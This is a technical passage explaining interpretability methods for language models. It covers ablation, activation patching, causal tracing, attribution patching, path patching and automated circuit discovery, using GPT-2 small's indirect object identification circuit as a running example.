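Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference on the running prompt from 3 to 2.9. The model can then prefer "Mary" almost as strongly without that head's information, at least with the chosen replacement. But in an ordinary run the head might contribute 1.0 to the difference directly, with later components making up 0.9 of that when it is ablated. The 0.1 drop correctly predicts the effect of deleting the head, but the direct contribution of 1.0 better explains how the intact model reaches its answer.

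A researcher can detect such cases with little compute by projecting the head's output in the clean run onto the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors, which gives the head's direct contribution. If that contribution is large and the ablation effect is small, later components are probably compensating. Ablating heads in pairs can then help identify the backups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing them all takes about 38 trillion operations per prompt. A head with a direct contribution near zero may still have a role, because it can affect the output entirely through later components.

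A small effect can also come from the measurement. The dataset used to compute the mean may preserve the information that the head supplies, as with the repeated names. The metric may also already be at its minimum. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found that GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task before any ablation, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The study instead measured log-probabilities, which can change even while accuracy stays at zero.

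Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is usually manageable when finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they tend to stand out even after heavy self-repair. The risk is greatest for moderately important components, because differences in self-repair can determine which of them a researcher includes in the circuit.

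## Activation patching and causal tracing

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a random input. In activation patching, the researcher instead chooses an input that differs from the original in one known way. A large effect then means the component carries information about what changed, whereas an ablation can lower the logit difference by removing anything the component supplies.

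### Two prompts and one replacement

The clean prompt is the running one, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts have 15 tokens, so the positions line up. The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 small on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, save those activations too, and record the logit difference.
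3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as one head's output at the last position, with its saved clean value.
4. Let the later layers run as usual and measure the logit difference again.

The usual score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the replacement closes:

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

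Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and −1.5 after the patch. The patch recovers 1.5 of the 6-point gap, so the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference for "Mary".

A patch can also get a high score by damaging the model. If the model is so disrupted that it favours neither name, the logit difference rises from −3 to 0 and the score is 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend checking the two names' logits separately.

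In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) patched GPT-2 small's residual stream at each layer and position, using almost the same pair of prompts. In the early layers, the patch restored the clean answer only at the second mention of the giver's name, "John". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position. This shows where the information about the giver's name goes, but not what the model does with it. The data fit two explanations. Heads at the second "John" may detect the repeat and pass that result on, or a head may copy the name to the last position, where later heads rule out any name that matches it.

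The choice of corrupted prompt determines what patching can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for this task, and the table shows them adapted to the running prompt.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Paul | Whether a name is repeated |
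| Anna and Tom … Paul | Everything that depends on the names |

These prompts can't be used to find the components that make the model predict a name rather than another kind of word, because the next word should be a name in every case. The logit difference doesn't measure their effect either. This is useful for isolating one mechanism, but a component with a low score may still matter to the sentence as a whole.

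Results also apply only to the kind of prompt the researcher used. Nanda describes a head in a four-layer model that worked as an induction head in one part of a task and as a previous-token head in another. Patching on a narrower set of prompts could have shown only one of these roles.

### Restoring and inserting

The four steps describe denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, by inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to bring the answer back, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer.

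The two tests can find different components. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and only C affects the output. C might work as an AND gate, which needs correct input from both A and B, or as an OR gate, for which either one is enough.

| Gate | Restoring A or B alone | Inserting a corrupted A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect, because the other input is still corrupted | Breaks the answer |
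| A OR B | Restores the answer | No effect, because the other input is still clean |

Patching C has an effect with either gate, whether clean activations are restored or corrupted ones are inserted. With an AND gate, restoring finds only C, while inserting finds all three components. With an OR gate, restoring finds all three and inserting finds only C. Heimersheim and Nanda compare AND gates to a later head that depends on an earlier one, and OR gates to redundant heads. Self-repair creates an OR gate, so inserting corrupted activations can make an important head look unimportant.

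Their example of an AND gate is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. The neuron's clean output already contains the results of everything that came before it, so someone who relied on restoring alone would wrongly conclude that the neuron produces the completion by itself. A successful restoration shows that the patched activations are enough from that point on, but it shows little about how the model produced them.

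To separate such dependencies, a researcher can patch a single connection between two components instead of a component's whole output.

### Causal tracing

Some questions have no obvious corrupted prompt. Causal tracing, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, designed it, creates one by adding random noise to the embeddings of the words that name the subject. (Some researchers use the name for any restoring patch.) For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise obscures "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". The researcher then restores one clean activation at a time and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns:

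$$\mathrm{IE} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and they repeated each test with ten noise samples. On average, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability from 27.0% to 8.5%, for a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

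At the last token of the subject, restoring the residual stream after a single layer recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs recovered about 8 points.

The figures for MLP and attention outputs come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one layer's output generally had a negligible effect. They therefore can't be used to trace a fact to one layer. The important token also varied between facts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive information about the manufacturer came from "Windows", not from the last word of the name.

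Meng and colleagues also restored an early state at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while the effects of states in higher layers depended little on later MLPs. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such change. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

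With ten tokens per prompt, causal tracing of the residual stream for 1,000 facts takes about 4.8 million forward passes. These passes require about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, more than half the number needed to train one sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Tracing the MLP outputs takes about as many operations again, as does tracing the attention outputs.

### Noise and metric

Meng and colleagues found similar traces with several kinds of noise, as long as it was strong enough to damage the prediction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) systematically compared corruption methods and metrics. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, that study found that noise only slightly weaker than Meng's can leave the model able to give the correct answer. Patching then has almost nothing to restore. Noised embeddings also match no real word,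 whereas a corrupted prompt keeps the input ordinary and changes a property the researcher chose. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts for these reasons.

The metric can change the result too, because probability does not rise in proportion to the logits. Suppose the model can output only "Mary" or "John". Raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of "Mary" from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 2 points. Measured by probability, a component that always adds 2 to the logit difference would look crucial in the first case and almost irrelevant in the second.

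This could also explain part of the gap between single layers and groups of ten. If ten MLP blocks each add 0.4 to a logit difference of −4, one block raises the probability by 0.9 points, while all ten together raise it by 48 points, over five times the sum of their separate effects. The logit difference would show ten equal contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, which takes little computation once the runs are done. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

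### Tracing does not show where to edit

If a fact is stored in certain layers, those layers seem the natural place to change it. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME, which treats an MLP block's output matrix $W$ as a memory. A vector $k_*$ that represents the subject should retrieve a vector $v_*$ that leads to the new answer. The edit makes this happen while disturbing other memories as little as possible:

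$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\left(C^{-1}k_*\right)^{\top}$$

Here $C$ summarises the vectors that the matrix usually receives, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between $v_*$ and what the matrix currently returns. On a standard set of questions, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single MLP layer reached 99.6%, even though Meng and colleagues applied it to layer 1, far from the traced peak. Success on the edited question is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

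In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing with editing on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how well ROME could insert a false answer there. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with larger effects.

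Larger tracing effects did not predict greater editing success. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME may have worked too well for tracing to make a difference, since its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, a task that has little practical use and closely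 resembles causal tracing itself.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a representation carries information about a fact, which is separate from where editing the weights would best change the answer, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others have contributed. Tracing also helped identify the last subject token as a good place for edits. They tested two models on short factual prompts in English, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

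The result weakens the common practice of confirming a location by editing the component found there and checking that the behaviour changes. The test also needs a comparison with edits elsewhere. The original interpretation persists nonetheless, and Kendiukhov still credits causal tracing with finding the primary site of factual storage in the middle MLP blocks.

### Attribution patching

Testing every head at every position of the running prompt takes

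$$144 \times 15 = 2{,}160 \text{ passes,}$$

or about 8 trillion operations. Testing every neuron at every position takes 552,960 passes. Starting with larger units reduces this. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 180 passes, and the researcher can then test individual heads only where the effect appears or moves.

In large models, patching every neuron activation can take too much compute even for a single prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP\** that a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Patching each one would take about $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly two-thirds as many as training Chinchilla on its 1.4 trillion tokens.

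Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients. Let $m(a)$ be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt as a function of one activation $a$, with the rest of the input fixed. An exact patch measures $m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corrupted}})$. If the change in $a$ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})^{\top}\,\nabla_a m(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

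Suppose a patch changes two numbers by 0.5 and −0.2, and their gradients are 2 and 1. The estimated effect is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$.

Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each number then needs one multiplication and one addition. On the running prompt, this takes about 15 billion operations, the same as four forward passes, whether the researcher wants estimates for 2,160 head outputs or 552,960 neuron activations. For the neurons, exact patching would take about 138,000 times as many operations.

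The estimates are also additive, so a head's estimated effect across all positions is the sum of its estimated effects at each position, and an MLP block's is the sum of its neurons' estimated effects. Effects measured by exact patching aren't generally additive.

### Where the approximation fails

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, attribution patching agreed well with exact patching for most head and block outputs, and for the heads' queries, keys and values. It agreed poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and layer normalisation makes its effect nonlinear. The first MLP block seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and a straight line between two words' representations may pass through states that don't correspond to any word.

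Missing an important component is worse than overrating an unimportant one, because researchers can catch overrated components by checking the highest estimates with exact patches. Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons why important components are missed.

Saturated attention is one case where the linear estimate of a patch's effect is inaccurate. Suppose a head chooses between "Mary" and one other token, and its score for "Mary" is 6 higher. The softmax gives "Mary" 99.8% of the weight, and the curve is almost flat there, so the gradient is only 0.0025. If a patched query lowers the gap from 6 to −2, the weight falls by 88 percentage points, but the linear estimate is a fall of $8 \times 0.0025$, or about 2 points.

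The gradient estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 4% too large, the estimated total is almost zero.

AtP\*, the improved version, has a remedy for each problem:

- **For queries and keys**, it calculates the patched attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for what follows. In the example above, it would use the true fall of 88 points. This takes less computation than two forward passes for all queries and keys together.
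- **For cancellation**, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the opposing effect exposes the component's direct contribution. Kramár and colleagues call this GradDrop.

On the running prompt, AtP\* takes at most about 110 billion operations, equivalent to 30 forward passes, and most of them are for GradDrop. In Kramár and colleagues' Pythia-12B example, the query and key correction produced most of the improvement for attention components, so a researcher with limited computation should probably add it first. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the components with low estimates, which gives a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

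Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that corrections at the patched component miss the main source of error, which is nonlinearity in the rest of the network. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. This criticism applies more to AtP\*'s treatment of attention than to GradDrop, which changes how gradients pass through later layers.

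Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta^{\top}\nabla_a m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to it. A second term that is large relative to the first is also a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

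However, the second term in the paper's formula needs a separate calculation for each component, with one forward and two backward passes, while an exact patch takes a single forward pass. For checking a short list of components, exact patching therefore seems to take less compute and be more accurate, and the paper is more useful for its account of why the estimates fail.

### Patching a single direction

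A head's output or an MLP block's activations can carry many kinds of information at once. To change only one, researchers patch along a direction $v$ of length 1 and leave everything perpendicular to it alone:

$$h' = h_{\text{corrupted}} + v\,v^{\top}(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

They often find $v$ by gradient descent, looking for the direction whose patch has the largest intended effect. With 10,000 pairs of prompts as long as the running one, this takes about $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations on GPT-2 small. (A related method tests whether a direction corresponds to a variable in a proposed algorithm.)

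In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can produce an illusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is 0 on both prompts. The model doesn't use this activation to distinguish the prompts, and patching all of it doesn't change the output.

Suppose we now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the two states is $(2, 0)$, and its projection onto $v$ is $(1, 1)$. Adding this to the corrupted state $(-1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate changes from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The patch has activated a pathway that was inactive on both prompts, using a difference that later layers don't use.

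MLP blocks offer many opportunities for this illusion. In GPT-2 small, each block reduces 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion on indirect object identification and factual recall. They also linked it to the editing dispute, because a ROME edit can likewise activate an otherwise inactive pathway in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact.

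To test for the illusion, a researcher can remove the part of $v$ that has no effect on later layers and patch along the rest. In the example, only the second coordinate remains, and it is the same on both prompts, so patching no longer has an effect.

Wu and colleagues replied that reasonable explanations can fail this test too. Suppose two neurons have values 1 and −1 on the clean prompt and −1 and 1 on the corrupted one, and later layers use only their sum. The sum is always 0, so patching both neurons does nothing, but patching the first alone raises it to 2. Most researchers would accept that the first neuron carries the information and affects the output, and that the second cancels it. Yet apart from scale, this is the earlier example with its axes rotated, so the first neuron fails the test for the same reason the diagonal direction did.

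Whether such a patch is misleading therefore depends partly on whether individual neurons are natural units, which cannot be determined from the geometry alone. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues did not reject the method, and they presented a direction on the same task that agreed with earlier analysis of the attention heads. In both examples, patching along one direction had an effect that patching the whole activation did not. This pattern is a reason to doubt that the direction explains the model's ordinary behaviour, since the activation as a whole makes no difference to the answer on the actual prompts.

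## Path patching and automated circuit discovery

Activation patching measures a component's total effect, because every later layer responds to the replaced value. It doesn't show which later components carry that effect to the output. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another and holds the other routes fixed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that found the circuit the model uses to complete the running example prompt.

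### Patching one connection

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head A affects the answer through the query of a later head, B. Path patching takes four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with A's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head's output held at its clean value. Save the query that B would compute.
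4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only B's query with the saved one, and let everything after B respond normally.

The third pass recomputes the MLP blocks, so a route from A to B that passes through an MLP block still counts as direct.

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3, and ordinary patching of head A's output lowers it to 1. Path patching from A straight to the logits might leave it at 3, while path patching from A to head B's query lowers it to 1.2. In that case, A affects the logit difference almost entirely by changing where B attends.

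The first two passes can be reused for every sender, so testing all 144 heads against one receiver takes at most 290 passes, or about 1.1 trillion operations. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, which raises the total to at least 200 trillion.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The researchers worked backwards from the logits, at each stage looking for heads that directly influenced those they had already found.

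They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Attention on the running prompt | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Direct effect on the logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Direct effect on the logits, in the wrong direction |
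| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" to second "John" | Effect on the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to first "John" | Effect on the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Effect on the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | Effect on the induction heads' keys |
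| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" to one or more names | Direct effect on the logits after removing the name movers |

Path patching shows that a connection matters but not what passes along it, so Wang and colleagues tested each role separately. To check that name movers copy names, they took the model's state at a name, applied a head's value and output weights, and converted the result into logits. For name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

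The S-inhibition heads get their name from the subject of the sentence, here John. When the researchers patched the connections from all four to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These heads also settle a question that patching the residual stream left open, which was whether the information that moves to the last position is John's name or the result of detecting the repeat. The researchers built prompts in which the two kinds of information disagreed and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from them. The results roughly followed

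$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Here $s_{\text{position}}$ is 1 if the heads carry the right position for the first "John" and −1 if they carry Mary's position. The name term works the same way, with 0 for an unrelated name. The position of the earlier "John" counts for more than twice as much as the name. Reversing the position alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which changed the answer.

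Path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads in this circuit act by changing where the name movers attend. A plausible description of the circuit can easily get such routes wrong. For example, Haklay and colleagues reproduce a GPT-5 answer that describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing John's logit at the final position.

The backup name movers appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. The logit difference fell by just 5%, an early example of self-repair. They kept the eight heads whose direct effect then exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers, and one mostly copies "John".

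### Testing the circuit

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages from the three-name prompts. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit, their measure is

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

The circuit therefore recovered 87% of the model's 3.56.

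Faithfulness does not show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model has two redundant mechanisms, either one alone can be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads $K$ are removed from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

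There are 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so the researchers could test only a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random heads or whole classes. It failed when they built up $K$ one head at a time to maximize the gap, which reached 3.09. The heads in these sets came from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head important. For example, with the other S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed at a threshold of 1% of the model's logit difference, but some only barely. Removing backup head 9.0 changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

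A simpler circuit of 13 heads shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. It leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and three others, yet its gap from the full model was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. But when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the model and this circuit, the model kept much more of its logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

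The circuit explains only the attention heads, and the researchers left the MLP blocks running in all their tests of it. Removing any single MLP block after the first made little difference, but removing all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The model therefore needs those blocks for this task.

### Testing many routes at once

Wang and colleagues patched routes between particular heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. The researcher lists the routes that supposedly matter, gives them the clean input, and gives all other routes a different input. If the list is right, the output should stay the same. The score is

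$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the listed routes kept}}{\text{average change with no routes kept}}$$

They used it on a two-layer model without MLP blocks to test the standard account of induction heads, in which a previous-token head supplies the induction head's key. They measured the change in loss on each token, on a scale where 0% meant that the account did no better than assuming the induction heads were irrelevant.

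The standard account describes a real mechanism but leaves out most of what these heads do on ordinary text. It explained only 28.2%. Adding routes through other first-layer heads that read the same tokens raised this to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. Accounting for one head that also copies earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur raised it to 73.5%.

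These scores measure whether the listed routes are sufficient. If five identical heads decide an answer by majority vote, a list with any three of them scores as well as a list with all five.

### The size of the search

Both studies relied on people to decide what to test next. A program could test everything, but there are many connections. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, and each pair has 12 × 12 possible connections between heads:

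$$66 \times 144 = 9{,}504$$

Treating each receiving head's query, key and value as separate inputs triples the count to 28,512. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) also includes the MLP blocks, the embedding and the output, and counts 32,491 connections, or edges.

Patching each edge once is feasible, at about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per pair of prompts. But a circuit is a set of edges, and the number of possible sets has nearly 9,800 digits, so no automated method tests them all.

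### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the manual procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery or ACDC, starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge with its value from the corrupted prompt and runs the model. It removes the edge permanently if

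$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \parallel H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \parallel H) < \tau$$

Here $H$ is the current circuit, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without the edge, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's predictions over the whole vocabulary are from the model's.

ACDC tests each edge at most once, so it never needs more than about 32,500 passes per pair of prompts on GPT-2 small. Combining queries, keys and values reduces the number of edges to about 11,600, and a run on 50 prompts with this smaller graph took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

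The eight-minute run found nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit, but missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, along with many heads that the original study had not described.

Some of these omissions occur because ACDC tests edges one at a time. If two heads are redundant, it removes the edge of whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the testing order determines which head appears in the circuit.

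Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence over the logit difference because a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the model, which makes it a poor explanation of the model. In their data, the model's logit difference in favour of "Mary" is about 4, but some circuits they found by maximising the logit difference exceeded 15.

### Scoring every edge with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient approximation from attribution patching to edges. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

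$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s clean and corrupted outputs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. EAP needs the same three passes as attribution patching, or about 16 billion operations on the running prompt, nearly 8,000 times fewer than patching each edge separately. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

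*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that EAP generally matched published circuits at least as well as ACDC did, even though EAP's individual estimates were poor. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically too large by a factor of about two. An estimate can be wrong in size and still separate important edges from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which gave better results in that model than EAP alone.

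EAP can miss important edges where the gradient is close to zero, as attribution patching does with saturated attention. Suppose the logit difference equals an activation $z$ up to a maximum of 1, and $z$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $z = 3$ is zero, so EAP estimates no change.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging gradients from several inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' token embeddings in $m$ steps:

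$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. If the activation changes evenly over five steps, its values in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only 0.6 lies on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimated change is −0.6. This is closer to the true −1 than EAP's estimate of zero. Five steps take about four times as many operations as EAP.

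On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's. Exact patching sometimes found more faithful circuits than either method. Hanna and colleagues also found that two circuits could both overlap heavily with a published one and still differ in faithfulness, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right heads but lack a necessary connection.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, credits attribution patching with reducing the need for human supervision. This applies to the search for a circuit, but someone still has to work out what the edges do. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the model's edges, which is 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

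### Learning a mask

Mask optimisation chooses all the edges together. It gives each edge $e$ a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted values:

$$z_e = m_e\,z_e^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_e)\,z_e^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to keep the model's predictions accurate while a penalty pushes as many as possible to zero. At the end, the program rounds each to 0 or 1. The model's own weights stay fixed. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method, Subnetwork Probing, to do this for heads and MLP blocks, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) does it for edges.

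An automated search can find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues ran Subnetwork Probing on networks whose weights they had reset, which removed the original behaviour, and to some extent it could still find subnetworks that imitated that behaviour. They considered it somewhat more prone to this error than ACDC.

Edge Pruning is slower than EAP on small datasets and can need much more memory. It used 32 H100 graphics processors on CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The circuits that Edge Pruning finds in large models can still contain hundreds of edges.

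The table compares the computation each method needs on GPT-2 small, assuming 100 pairs of 15-token prompts, or 3,000 training steps with 32 pairs per step for mask optimisation.

| Method | Passes per pair of prompts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching, all heads to one receiver | Up to 290 forward | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| ACDC, all edges | Up to about 32,500 forward | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ |
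| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | $6.0 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Mask optimisation | 2 forward, 1 backward at every step | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ |

### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

All these methods rely on faithfulness, either to choose edges or to judge the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that faithfulness scores change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation. It concludes that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

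Researchers have scored the indirect object identification circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated heads and got a score of 87%. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the circuit as 1,041 edges and replaced the values on the other edges with values from corrupted prompts. The resulting logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the model's 4.11. A third version of the circuit, with 963 edges, gave the same answer as the model on 99% of prompts. These tests differ in several ways, so the gaps between their scores can't be attributed to any one choice.

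The baseline alone can also change a score. Hanna and colleagues scale faithfulness like a patching score, with the model's performance on corrupted prompts set to 0 and its performance on clean prompts set to 1.

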